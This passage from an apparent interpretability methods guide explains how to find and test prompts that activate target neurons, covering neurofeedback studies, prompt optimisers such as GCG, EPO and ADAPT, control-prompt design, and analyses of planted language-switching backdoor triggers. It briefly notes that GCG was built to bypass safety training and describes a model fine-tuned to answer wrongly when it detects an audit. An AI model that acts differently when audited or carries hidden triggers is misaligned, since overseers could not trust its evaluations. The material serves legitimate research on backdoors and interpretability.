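Dial Rank is a rank correlation, where 1 means a perfect order. The Engage values far exceed the usual cut-offs for effect sizes, but the baseline's standard deviation is probably small because the baseline consists of short, neutral sentences unrelated to bread. Engage also uses the best layer for each model, which makes it positive even when there is no real effect.

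An overall score from 0 to 1 combines the six measures. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest (0.538) and GPT-OSS 120B lowest (0.059). Size did not predict the score, and within most model families the newer models scored lower. A trigger of this kind may therefore work well in one model and barely at all in its successor.

The prompt "think about bread" adds both a request and the word "bread", and the word alone might change the hidden state. "Do not think about bread" is therefore a better control than no instruction, because it keeps the word and reverses the request. In Gemma 3 27B, the request to think about bread raised the measurement at nearly every token, while the request not to left it close to its level with no instruction, so mentioning bread was not enough to cause the rise. The two prompts still differ by the words "do not", which no wording of this pair can avoid.

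Small changes in wording had large effects. Asking for intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4 "out of 4" gave well-ordered responses in most models. "Think intensely about" was much less reliable, and in Mistral Small 3.1 24B it produced a weaker response than plain "think about". For a graded trigger, numbers are worth testing as well as adverbs.

Kowalski and colleagues discarded replies that differed too much from the target sentence. This left only 68% of Olmo 3 7B's trials, which may not be typical. The rule also allows small errors. By its formula, a reply that added the word "bread" to a 50-character sentence would still pass, and that word alone could raise the measurement. Putting the sentence into the reply directly, instead of letting the model write it, removes both problems.

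To check that an instruction raises activation along the intended direction specifically, they had Gemma 3 27B factor polynomials while thinking about one of 30 concepts. They then subtracted the average rise along the other 29 concepts' directions from the rise along the chosen concept's direction. The corrected rise stayed positive as the problems got harder and accuracy fell from 96% to 11%, although at the hardest level the uncertainty interval included zero. The same subtraction works for neurons, using the target sets for other concepts instead of the other directions.

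### Showing the model a score

Some properties have no name to use in an instruction. In neurofeedback, an older method from neuroscience, researchers compute a number from a person's brain activity, show it to them, and ask them to raise or lower it using any mental strategy they like. Li and colleagues adapted this method to language models by using the example sentences described earlier, each labelled from the model's own activations. They took the sentences from a collection of short first-person accounts of moral and immoral acts.

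After up to 256 examples, the model had to match one of the two labels. In what Li and colleagues call explicit control, it wrote a new sentence. In implicit control, they supplied a random sentence from the collection, so the model could only process the given words differently. Both versions moved activations in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, most strongly along the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. The effect was generally larger in deeper layers and bigger models. Implicit control was much weaker than explicit control, and close to zero in early layers.

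This gap suggests that much of the explicit effect comes from the words the model wrote. A model that has seen the labels can infer that moral sentences get a 1 and then write a moral sentence. Those words would raise the activations no matter who wrote them. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) supports this reading with a related task, in which the model predicts the label of a new sentence. For labels based on the main directions of variation in the hidden states, simple classifiers given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, matched or beat the predictions of Llama 3.1 models. The paper also tested labels from a direction with no particular meaning, found by training a classifier on randomly shuffled moral labels. On these, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label.

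### Exchanging the writer

In October 2026, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, published a design that tests these possibilities separately. A model receives a score after every sentence and must push it as high or as low as it can. If the score moves as instructed, there are three possible explanations:

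- Learning from the scores: the conversation reveals which kinds of sentence score high, and the model writes more of them. This requires no access to its activations.
- Access to activations: the model uses information about its own activations to choose better sentences.
- Altered processing: the model processes a sentence differently because of the instruction and the scores, no matter who wrote it.

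To tell the first two apart, Baldelli and colleagues had one model write the sentences and computed the score from the activations of a second model, the subject. The outside writer receives the same conversation and scores as the subject would, so it can learn from the scores equally well, but it has no access to the subject's activations. If models use access to their own activations, a model should be able to move its own score further than an equally skilled outside writer can.

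Writers differ in skill and some subjects are easier to move than others, so the comparison has to allow for both. Baldelli and colleagues estimate from the mixed pairs an average effect m, an adjustment a for each writer and an adjustment b for each subject. They then calculate

excess = effect of the model on itself − max(0, m + a + b)

Suppose the average effect is 6 points. Suppose also that a certain model moves other models' scores by 8 points more than the average writer does, and that its own score moves 2 points less than average when others write. The predicted effect when this model writes for itself is 6 + 8 − 2 = 12 points. A result of 20 would be evidence that the model has access to its activations, but a result of 12 would not. Altered processing does not add to the excess over the prediction, because it would happen with any writer and is already part of b.

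Five models each took both roles, in all 25 combinations. A few of the 42 scores measured concepts such as sentiment, but most measured directions or patterns in the hidden states that are hard to guess from the text. Each score was scaled so that the middle 98% of a set of reference sentences spanned 100 points. Every session had a matching control session that displayed random scores, because activations also change as a conversation gets longer.

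Over 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models moved theirs by less than one. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' scores by similar amounts, and no model moved its own scores significantly more than it moved those of others. Learning from the scores therefore explains at least part of the effect, even though the experimenters tried to make the scores hard to guess.

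Testing for altered processing requires another method, which keeps the sentence the same. Baldelli and colleagues credit this idea to Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, who had found no reliable control with it. Baldelli and colleagues inserted one fixed sentence as the model's reply at every turn, for 30 turns, and compared sessions that asked for a high score with sessions that asked for a low one. Because the model doesn't choose the words, only altered processing can make the scores differ. On a 100-point scale, the difference was within 0.2 points of zero in seven of the ten models. The other three showed real but tiny differences: 0.4 points in Gemma-4-31B, 1.1 in Qwen3.6-27B and 1.8 in Qwen3.5-27B.

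Naming a concept seems to work much better than showing a score, and the two methods may draw on different abilities. Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B were among the five lowest-scoring models on Kowalski and colleagues' benchmark, but were two of the three that responded to feedback here. The studies also measured different directions, so the comparison is rough.

In a follow-up that used classifiers trained to detect properties such as deception, the scores for the same sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. Anyone who measures a trigger in the middle of a conversation should therefore compare prompts at the same turn.

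### From directions to neurons

None of these instruction studies recorded single MLP neurons. Li and colleagues list MLP activations among the things still to examine. A rise along a direction can nevertheless suggest which neurons to look at. If the hidden state moves by Δ along a direction v of length 1, then, ignoring the normalising step, the weighted sum entering a neuron in the next MLP changes by

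Δ × (w · v)

where w is the neuron's list of input weights. Suppose that Δ is 3 and w · v is 0.4, so the sum rises by 1.2. For a GELU neuron that starts at 0.5, the activation rises from 0.35 to 1.62. If it starts at −4 instead, the activation stays near zero. A neuron whose weights are at right angles to v doesn't respond at all. The same instruction can therefore move a direction a long way and leave a particular target set unchanged, so a result about the direction cannot replace the manipulation check.

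Attention heads also write to the hidden state, so the rise may not come from neurons. In 19 of the 25 models that Kowalski and colleagues tested, the response to "think about" was strongest in the last 15% of the network's depth. Instructions of this kind probably work better for target sets in late layers than for early ones such as the sink neurons.

Asking a model to activate neuron 7890 of layer 1 is unlikely to work. No model in the benchmark could concentrate its response in a requested layer, let alone a requested neuron. People have learned to control single neurons in their own brains through feedback, but Li and colleagues point out that such experiments usually last hours or days, long enough for connections in the brain to change. A model's weights, by contrast, don't change while it processes a prompt.

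The controls carry over more easily than the results. An experimenter can compute the displayed score from a target set instead of a direction, and exchange writers in the same way. If a trigger changes what the model writes, activations recorded on the reply mix the effects of the trigger and the new words. Recording on identical tokens avoids this.

### Drafting a trigger and its variants

The following procedure uses the selection prompts for every step except the last. In the example, the experimenter believes that the target set responds to nouns for men.

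1. Write down the property, the neurons, the token at which to measure them and the direction in which their activations should change.
2. Write one triggered prompt and change as little as possible to make its control, as in "The king said that" and "The queen said that". Check that both have the same number of tokens and that the measured token is identical.
3. List everything else that changed. "King" is shorter and more common than "queen", so add pairs in which the male noun is the longer or rarer one.
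4. Write many pairs with different nouns and sentence patterns. Keep both members of a pair together when dividing prompts into selection and held-out sets.
5. Add variants that should change the response by a known amount or not at all: two male nouns instead of one, a paraphrase, or a sentence about a table. For a repetition trigger, vary the token as well as the number of copies.
6. Record the neurons on ordinary text and on first tokens, to look for inputs that activate them for other reasons.
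7. Choose the final wording, keep a list of the versions that failed, and only then run the held-out prompts.

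## Searching for a trigger by optimisation

To write a trigger by hand, an experimenter needs a guess about what the target neurons respond to. An experimenter without one can use a program to search for text that activates them. The program needs a number to maximise, such as one neuron's activation at the last token or the score S for a whole target set.

### Searching a corpus

The simplest method is to run the model on a large collection of text and read the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. A single pass can record the activations of thousands of neurons, so the compute per neuron is low in a large survey but high for one or two neurons. The passages are ordinary text, so they are easier to read and vary than most prompts an optimiser produces.

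The result depends heavily on the collection. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four sources and read the ten sentences with the highest values for randomly chosen units, which were entries of the final hidden state, not MLP neurons. For unit 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked what songs mean, those from Wikipedia began with dates and described historical events, and those from novels described somebody taking out an object such as a business card. On average, the units showed 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

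Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in the hidden state. Both annotators saw a pattern in 82% of the sets of ten top-activating sentences for these directions, compared with 80% for single units and 14% for sentences drawn at random. A clear theme among a unit's top sentences is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects that theme.

A corpus also leaves out many strong inputs. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) studied an MLP neuron in Pythia-12B that responds to phrases introducing an example. They found by optimisation that the misspelling "exmaple" activates it strongly, as do odd combinations such as "ie for example". Optimised prompts about as predictable as ordinary text reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than anything in 500 million tokens of the model's training data. For random directions in the hidden state, however,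 a search of 100 million tokens did slightly better than the optimiser when the optimised prompts had to stay reasonably natural.

### Why gradients only suggest replacements

With an image model, a program can nudge every pixel slightly in the direction that raises a neuron's activation, and repeat. Text doesn't allow this, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "dog". The program could adjust the embeddings instead, but the result usually matches no real token, and replacing it with the nearest token can lose much of the activation.

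Trying every prompt is impossible. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ prompts of ten tokens, and 502,560 ways to change just one token in any of them. The gradient helps to narrow these down. If e_old is the embedding of the current token and e_new that of a possible replacement, then

predicted change in activation = (e_new − e_old) · ∂f/∂e

where ∂f/∂e is the gradient of the activation f with respect to the embedding at that position. One backward pass is enough to score every token in the vocabulary at every position. But the prediction assumes a small step, and exchanging one token for another is a large one. The program therefore has to run the promising replacements through the model to see what they really do.

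Cardoso and colleagues measured how good the gradient's suggested token replacements are for 50 sparse-autoencoder features. They drew replacements from the gradient's 1,024 top-ranked tokens. Tokens near the top of this list were barely more likely to raise the activation than tokens near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The gradient also missed many good replacements. Some of the worst-ranked tokens that helped were punctuation and formatting.

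### Greedy coordinate gradient and beam search

Greedy coordinate gradient, or GCG, turns these suggestions into a search. Researchers developed it in 2023 to find prompts that bypass a model's safety training. Applied to a neuron, it works as follows:

1. Start with any prompt, such as a row of random tokens.
2. Compute the gradient and list the k most promising tokens for each position.
3. Create a batch of candidates, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the lists.
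4. Run every candidate through the model, keep the one with the highest activation, and return to step 2.

GCG does not optimise for readable text, so it usually produces gibberish. It can also get stuck at a prompt that no single-token replacement improves, even if changing two tokens together would.

Beam search builds a prompt from left to right and needs no gradients. The version that Cardoso and colleagues tested, BEAST, keeps a fixed number of prompts, called the beam. It extends each one with several tokens sampled from the model's predictions, then keeps the best extensions as the next beam. Each step takes little compute because the same run of the model gives both the activation and the predictions for the next token.

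BEAST's weakness is that it can't revise earlier tokens. Cardoso and colleagues imagine a feature that fires only on the token "foo". Since they measure activation at the last token, every extension has to end in "foo" again, and the search produces "foo foo foo". Better words before a single "foo" might have produced a higher activation.

### The penalty for improbable text

Evolutionary prompt optimisation (EPO), the method of Thompson and colleagues, builds on GCG but adds a penalty for improbable text. It maximises

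L(t) = f(t) − λ × C(t)

C(t) = −(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

where t is a prompt of n tokens, f(t) is the activation, and λ is the weight of the penalty. C(t) is the prompt's cross-entropy, the average loss of a language model that predicts it token by token. It is high when the tokens are improbable. For 12-token pieces of Pythia's training data, it averages 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1, and Thompson and colleagues treat values below 6 as within the normal range.

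The weight can decide which prompt wins. In this invented example, the last three columns show L:

| Prompt | f | C | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence | 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | **−1.0** |
| Odd but readable | 8 | 5.0 | 8.0 | **3.0** | −2.0 |
| Gibberish | 10 | 9.0 | **10.0** | 1.0 | −8.0 |

The gibberish scores highest if λ is below 0.5, the odd sentence if λ is between 0.5 and 1.33, and the ordinary sentence if λ is above 1.33. These limits depend on the scale of the neuron's activations. If all three activations were ten times larger, the gibberish would score highest even at λ = 2, so a value of λ that suits one neuron may have almost no effect on another.

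EPO keeps a population of prompts, one for each of several weights, so it doesn't need a single weight. In every round, it creates variants of each prompt using GCG's method, pools them, and selects the best variant for each weight. With weights of 0.1, 1 and 2, it would keep all three prompts in the table. At regular intervals, EPO deletes all but one prompt and rebuilds the population from it, which helps it escape local optima.

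Thompson and colleagues used eight weights from 0.1 to 10 and 300 rounds, which took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU). They ran this search 60 times on the "example" neuron, each time from different random tokens, and the highest activation in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Someone who ran the search only once could easily have concluded that nothing activates this neuron strongly.

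### ADAPT

ADAPT, Cardoso and colleagues' method, combines beam search with GCG. It first runs several beam searches, which can insert tokens in the middle of a prompt as well as at the end. The best prompts from each search form a group. ADAPT then improves them in rounds, choosing at random between replacements based on the gradient and ones sampled from the model's predictions. Each group keeps its best prompts even if another group has better ones, so variants of one early success can't fill the whole population. The fluency penalty starts low and rises during the run, so it interferes little with the early search.

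Cardoso and colleagues compared the four methods on 486 sparse-autoencoder features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They chose features that vary in how often they fire, how many different tokens activate them, and how concentrated the response is. A run took about 80 seconds on one GPU.

| Method | Iterations | Tokens in prompt | Prompts kept | Features on which ADAPT reached a higher activation |
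|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 50 | 10 | 6 | 70.4% |
| BEAST | 10 | 10 | 128 | 84.0% |
| EPO | 50 | 8–15 | 6 | 78.6% |
| ADAPT | 25, after beam search | 10 | 10 | – |

These percentages do not show whether an activation was high for its feature, so Cardoso and colleagues also calculated its ratio to the feature's highest dataset activation and its rank against the top 15 dataset examples. ADAPT's average ratio matched or beat those of the other methods in every layer. Among the older methods, GCG did best in the early layers and BEAST in the last ones. The two often failed on different features, which supports the decision to combine them.

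GCG's results also varied by chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran it several times from the same starting prompt, the final activations typically differed by 20% of the feature's highest dataset activation. Starting from text the model generated gave a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. EPO's weakness was that its population soon consisted of slight variations on one prompt, whereas GCG improved six prompts independently.

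### Does a trigger need to be fluent?

Cardoso and colleagues tested whether a fluency penalty helps the search by steering it away from meaningless prompts where it would get stuck. They added the penalty to GCG on 50 mostly difficult features, with weights from 0.3 to 9. The penalty hindered the search, with larger weights producing lower activations across the whole set.

The penalty could still make the results easier to understand. Three raters, one of them an author of the paper, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). A penalty with a weight of 1 made no significant difference to GCG's scores, while ADAPT scored significantly higher than GCG. Prompts with higher activation tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645 for GCG), and those that activated the feature more strongly than every dataset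 example were nearly always understandable. However, the raters could see an explanation of each feature, and working out an unknown pattern from the prompt alone would be harder.

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) requires prompts to be fluent. Of its 715 tasks, 205 involve activating sparse-autoencoder features. The main comparison counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Values below 3 often mean that the prompt repeats one word, and values above 9 are clearly unnatural. In a check on 80 sentences, people's fluency ratings followed cross-entropy closely (rank correlation 0.94).

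Under this rule, the ranking of the older methods reverses. On features from the same Gemma model, EPO beat GCG 92.4% of the time when both had an eligible prompt. In the test by Cardoso and colleagues, which counted activation alone, GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of features. The settings also differed (Graham and colleagues gave EPO 150 iterations and 36 tokens), but the different measures probably explain much of the reversal. Raw activation is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method when an experiment needs readable text.

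Graham and colleagues also propose two extensions of EPO. EPO-Assist asks GPT-4o, a larger language model, to rewrite the current prompts every 50 iterations. EPO-Inpainting keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has another model fill in the text around them. Both can change several tokens at once, which EPO can't do. EPO-Assist did better than plain EPO on 57% of the features, and EPO-Inpainting did better on 60%. When GPT-4o worked alone from a description of the feature and its top dataset examples, it did worse than EPO on 97.3% of the features. One reason is that such descriptions can be wrong. For example, GPT-4o was misled by the description of a feature that mostly fires on the number "1", while the optimisers found prompts that activated it strongly.

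Fluent triggers are also easier to match with control prompts. Gibberish is unusual in many ways at once, so it is hard to write a control prompt that differs from it in only one.

### Activating two units, or only one

Sometimes the experimenter wants two units to be active at the same token. Adding their activations together doesn't work well, because the search can maximise one and ignore the other. Cardoso and colleagues instead maximise

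(f₁^0.1 + f₂^0.1)^10

where f₁ and f₂ are the activations of the two features. Activations of 5 and 5, 9 and 1, or 10 and 0 all have a sum of 10, but this formula gives them 5,120, about 3,260 and 10. The search therefore gains most by raising whichever feature is weaker. For one feature that responds to Marvel films and another that responds to magnets, ADAPT found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. Not every pair can be activated together. Two features that each need a different word at the last token will exclude each other. Of the three successful pairs that Cardoso and colleagues show, two combined a feature that responds to particular tokens with one that responds to a general topic, and the Marvel and magnets pair combined two general topics.

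Raising one unit while restraining another requires an objective that subtracts the second unit's activation from the first's. Graham and colleagues apply the same idea to outputs. In their story tasks, the program may rewrite one sentence of a short story so that the model scores one word higher than another as the continuation. The objective is the score of the wanted word minus the score of the unwanted one.

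With neurons, a plain difference has a drawback: the search can increase it by pushing the second neuron down instead of raising the first. Gated neurons make this easy because they can become strongly negative. It is safer to penalise only a rise above the control level:

L(t) = f_target − μ × max(0, f_other − f_other on the control prompt) − λ × C(t)

Suppose the other neuron's control level is 1. One prompt activates the target neuron to 8 and the other neuron to 6, while a second prompt activates them to 6 and 1. Ignoring fluency, the first prompt scores higher with μ = 0 (8 against 6), but the second scores higher with μ = 1 (6 against 3). Neurons included in the penalty no longer provide an independent test of selectivity, so the experimenter should leave some out and check those afterwards.

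### Shortcuts

An optimiser can maximise its target number in ways that defeat the purpose of the search. In one story, a politician proposes a healthcare plan and experts find it "rash" or "sound". To make "rash" more likely, EPO inserted "shingles" and "fever headache", which suggest a skin condition instead of a hasty decision. EPO put the wanted word itself into the sentence in eight of 20 sampled stories, and EPO-Assist did so in two. A filter that rejects candidates containing the word prevents this, and Thompson and colleagues used one when they searched for prompts that make a model predict "dog".

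Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, found a similar shortcut. They used EPO to find prompts that reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. The sycophantic answer was often labelled A, and some of the optimised prompts contained the letter "b", which made the model more likely to choose B. The search targeted a direction in the hidden state rather than the answer itself, so choosing an internal target doesn't prevent shortcuts.

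An internal target can still make the search much easier. For one task in ContextBench, Graham and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer questions wrongly when the prompt suggests that an audit is under way. EPO failed to find such prompts when its objective was the score of the wrong answer. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe to detect the audit prompts and used the probe's direction as the target. The resulting prompts were much closer to the real ones and produced wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. Training the probe required examples of the trigger, though, which an experimenter searching for an unknown trigger doesn't have.

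### What an optimised prompt proves

An optimised prompt proves that at least one input can drive the unit to the measured activation, but it does not show what normally activates the unit. For the "example" neuron, activations above 5 came almost entirely from phrases related to examples, though many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. If ordinary text rarely takes the neuron above 5, the label "example" describes only a small part of its activity. Reading corpus passages from the whole range of activations, not just the top, would show what else it responds to.

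*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses an adapted version of GCG to find inputs that manipulate the concepts a sparse autoencoder appears to detect. A strong response to an optimised prompt therefore does not prove that the prompt contains the concept in the unit's label.

The prompt's high activation is also guaranteed, because the program selected the prompt for it. The experimenter should run three further tests before using the prompt as a trigger.

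A prompt may work only next to the words it was optimised with. Saini and colleagues attached each candidate prompt to a changing batch of questions during the search, then tested the finished prompts on questions the search had not used. In Llama 3.1 8B, one version of their method reduced sycophantic answers from 72.5% to 49.9%. They count this as success because 50% means no preference for agreeing, but a model that answered at random would also score about 50%. The equivalent test for a neuron experiment is to insert the prompt into held-out passages and record the target set's activations in each one.

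**Several independent solutions.** A single prompt contains many accidental details. For example, Saini and colleagues found the prompt "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher," for sycophancy, and its wording gives no clue to why it works. Comparing solutions from separate starting points helps to distinguish the accidental details from the important ones. For the "example" neuron, the solutions included "for example", "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". These share a function but no single word, so the neuron cannot be responding only to the token "example". The prompts in one EPO population are usually variants of each other and should count as one solution. A property suggested by the solutions can then be tested with paraphrases and counterexamples.

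**Other neurons.** Strange text may activate much of the layer, so the experimenter should calculate the specificity score on the new passages. Saini and colleagues did a related check by counting active sparse-autoencoder features. About 50 features were active per token without their prompts, and 50 to 60 with the prompts from one version of the method. Similar counts are only partly reassuring, because different features could be active.

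A stricter control is to run the same search for other neurons in the layer and record the target neurons' activations on the resulting prompts. These prompts are as long as the trigger and about as strange, but they were optimised for different neurons. If the target neurons respond to them almost as strongly as to their own trigger, they are probably responding to strange text in general. Saini and colleagues used the same idea with directions. Prompts optimised for a random direction left Llama's rate of sycophantic answers at 74.1%, so adding optimised text was not enough to change the behaviour.

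## Testing which property of the prompt matters

Whether a person wrote it or a program found it, a trigger always has properties besides the one the experimenter has in mind. The manipulation check can't show which property the target neurons respond to, so the experimenter needs control prompts that separate the intended property from the others that usually come with it.

### Control prompts for seven rival explanations

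In an invented example, a target set of neurons seems to respond to apologies. The triggered prompt is: `"I'm sorry I broke the vase," he said.` The experimenter measures the neurons at "said". Seven other properties often change along with the intended one, and the table gives a control prompt for each. Some controls remove the apology but keep the rival property, so neurons that detect apologies should respond weakly. The others keep the apology but change the rival property, so these neurons should still respond strongly.

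| Rival property | Control prompt | Response expected from apology neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Particular word | "It was a sorry sight," he said | low |
| Length | "I'm glad I found the vase," he said | low |
| Position | The shop was about to close. "I'm sorry I broke the vase," he said | high |
| Rarity | "I'm sorry I broke the astrolabe," he said | high |
| Format | I'm sorry I broke the vase, he said | high |
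| Topic | "The vase broke in the fire," he said | low |
| Predicted output | "The baby is asleep," he said | low |

The last row matters most for neurons in late layers, which may respond to the word the model is about to predict. The model might predict "quietly" after "said" both when the preceding text is an apology and when it is the sentence about the baby.

Each control works only if it matches the trigger in the intended way. The experimenter can compare the prompts' lengths with the tokenizer and their probabilities with the cross-entropy. The sentence about the baby is useful only if "quietly" is about as likely after it as after the apology. Every control also differs from the trigger in unintended ways ("glad" is cheerful as well as unapologetic), so each row needs several prompts.

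Averaging the controls is a mistake because it can hide a single high score. Suppose the trigger gives a score of 2.1, three of the four controls that should be low give 0.4, and the fourth, "It was a sorry sight", gives 1.9. The controls average about 0.8, far below the trigger, but the 1.9 alone is enough to refute the label "apology neurons".

### Varying the word and the meaning separately

Prompts that share a meaning usually share vocabulary, so the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that particular words cause the activation. A two-by-two design uses four prompts to vary a cue word and the intended meaning independently. The table shows invented values of S, the scaled average activation, for three target sets.

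| Prompt | Word neurons | Apology neurons | Combination neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| a. "I'm sorry I broke it," he said | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| b. "Forgive me for breaking it," he said | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| c. "It was a sorry sight," he said | 1.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d. "It was a lovely sight," he said | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Effect of the word | 1.55 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Effect of the meaning | 0.15 | 1.60 | 0.85 |
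| Interaction | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 |

The last three rows come from these formulas, where a, b, c and d are the scores on the four prompts:

effect of the word = [(a − b) + (c − d)] / 2

effect of the meaning = [(a − c) + (b − d)] / 2

interaction = (a − b) − (c − d)

Comparing only prompts a and d gives a difference of 1.7 for all three sets, which looks like good evidence of apology neurons each time. This difference is always the sum of the word effect and the meaning effect. For the word neurons, 1.55 of the 1.7 comes from the word "sorry". The interaction shows whether the word matters more when it is part of an apology. It is large for the combination neurons because they respond only to apologies that use the word.

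A large interaction can come from the neuron's activation function alone, so it doesn't prove that the model combines the two properties in an elaborate way. Suppose that the weighted sum entering a GELU neuron is −3 for prompt d, and that the word and the apology each add 2. The sums for prompts a to d are then 1, −1, −1 and −3, with no interaction. But the activations are 0.84, −0.16, −0.16 and about 0. These do show an interaction, because GELU maps negative sums to values near 0. Recording the weighted sum as well as the activation shows where such an interaction comes from.

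The experimenter should also calculate the effects for each neuron before averaging. If a target set is half the word neurons above and half the apology neurons, its average word effect is about 0.83 and its average meaning effect is about 0.88. The set seems to respond to both properties, although hardly any single neuron in it does.

One group of four sentences is weak evidence. With 30 groups that use different cue words and different ways to apologise, the experimenter can calculate the three effects within each group and test them with n = 30. Prompts like c are the hardest to write because using a word without its usual meaning often requires an odd sentence, so the experimenter should check that these prompts are not much less probable than the rest.

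### Phrases that switch the language

The effect of a trigger's words is easier to separate from the effect of their meaning when that meaning is irrelevant to the behaviour. The developers of GAPERON, a family of French-English language models, planted two such triggers in the training data, each made of three Latin words. One makes a model switch from English to French, and the other makes it switch from English to German. This harmless behaviour lets researchers study backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a secret phrase.

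In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. As controls, they wrote ten fake Latin phrases for each language. Each had as many tokens as the real trigger, divided among its words in the same way, so the controls matched the trigger in length, position and general appearance. Using ten phrases averaged out the peculiarities of any single one.

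They took 1,000 English web passages, cut each after 20 to 100 words, and added a real or a fake phrase. They then reran the prompt with the fake phrase, gave one attention head its average output on prompts with the real phrase, and calculated

Δ = log p(target token, with the patch) − log p(target token, without the patch)

where the target token is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. A Δ of 1 means that the patch made this token about 2.7 times as likely. The average output keeps only what the real phrase adds in every passage.

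To find the heads that handle language naturally, Lasnier and colleagues left out the Latin phrases and patched from a prompt in one language, such as French, to the same prompt in English. They ranked the heads by Δ in each experiment and compared the top ten. The Jaccard index, the size of two sets' overlap divided by the size of their union, was between 0.18 and 0.43 across languages and model sizes, which means the two top-ten lists had three to six heads in common. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the lists had five in common for French and six for German. The researchers conclude that the planted phrases use the model's existing language components.

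They calculate that the expected index would be below 0.01 by chance. This assumes that every head is equally likely to reach the top ten. But some heads may strongly affect the next token in many tasks, which would produce an overlap that has nothing to do with language. The top ten heads for an unrelated task would make a better comparison.

The fake phrases also can't match the real one in predicted output, because only the real one leads to French or German. Three heads that ranked high in both French experiments are in layers 27 and 30 of the 8-billion-parameter model, close to its output. They probably help produce French rather than recognise the Latin phrase. Patching whole layers instead of heads showed that information about the phrase forms much earlier, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the model.

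Ablating the shared heads made the models worse at predicting German continuations, both after the Latin phrase and after German text. It had no significant effect on French continuations in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that the large amount of French in the training data made French a default language for these models.

### Changing the baseline

A second study of the same models used a different baseline. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, worked with the French phrase in the 8-billion-parameter model, because their results for German were inconsistent. Instead of a fake phrase, they replaced the embeddings of the phrase's nine tokens with random noise. They then restored one component at a time to its value from the run with the real phrase and calculated

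recovery = (patched − noise) / (triggered − noise) × 100%

Each term is the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. If this difference is 8 with the phrase and −2 with the noise, a patch that raises it from −2 to 4.2 recovers 62% of the gap.

The last layer's MLP recovered about 62%. In layers 3 to 6, where much of the information from the nine tokens comes together, no single attention head recovered more than about 3%, and the ten strongest heads together recovered 20–25%.

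Noise is a cruder control than a fake phrase. Kulumba and colleagues acknowledge that too little noise can leave the trigger phrase recognisable, while too much can disrupt the model in general. Noise also isn't text, so it differs from the trigger phrase in nearly every way, and a component that responds to any real word could appear to respond to the trigger phrase specifically.

Another control used the same nine tokens in random order. The scrambled tokens produced almost no effect in any of the 128 heads in layers 3 to 6, so these heads carry information about how the tokens are arranged and not just which ones are present. The phrase still usually worked when whole words were reordered. It worked 98.9% of the time in its original order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 69.8% of the time in complete reverse. The trigger is therefore closer to "these three words, in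 almost any order" than to one exact phrase. A fake phrase could not have shown this, because it changes the words as well as their order.

| Compared with the real phrase | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fake phrase | length, position, tokens per word, general appearance | the words, the predicted language |
| Noise | the number of positions | almost everything about the phrase |
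| Scrambled tokens | the nine tokens | their order, and so the words they form |
| Reordered words | the three words | their order |

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at each layer to distinguish French from English and applied the probes to the scrambled prompts. At layer 0, the probe gave these prompts about a 50% chance of being French, although they contained no French and did not activate the backdoor. By layer 4, the figure was below 10%. The tokens alone are therefore enough to produce a high value at layer 0. Without this control, a high value there after the real phrase might have been mistaken for early recognition of the trigger.

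Despite their different baselines, the two studies roughly agree on where the model recognises the phrase. Kulumba and colleagues place this in layers 3 to 7 of 32, or about 9% to 22% of the way through. The results for the late layers are harder to reconcile, since one study emphasises a few shared attention heads and the other the last MLP. The baselines may not be the only reason for this difference, because the studies also measured the output differently.

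Lasnier and colleagues compared attention heads. Kulumba and colleagues patched heads and whole layers, including MLP layers, but not single neurons. The overlap of 0.18 to 0.43 is therefore not evidence that a planted phrase activates the same neurons as ordinary French or German.

### Inserting a few tokens into other text

Reasoning is a much broader property than a fixed phrase, but worked solutions often use words such as "wait", "let" and "therefore". Neurons or features chosen by comparing reasoning with other text may respond only to these words. Ma and colleagues tested this for sparse-autoencoder features in six open models.

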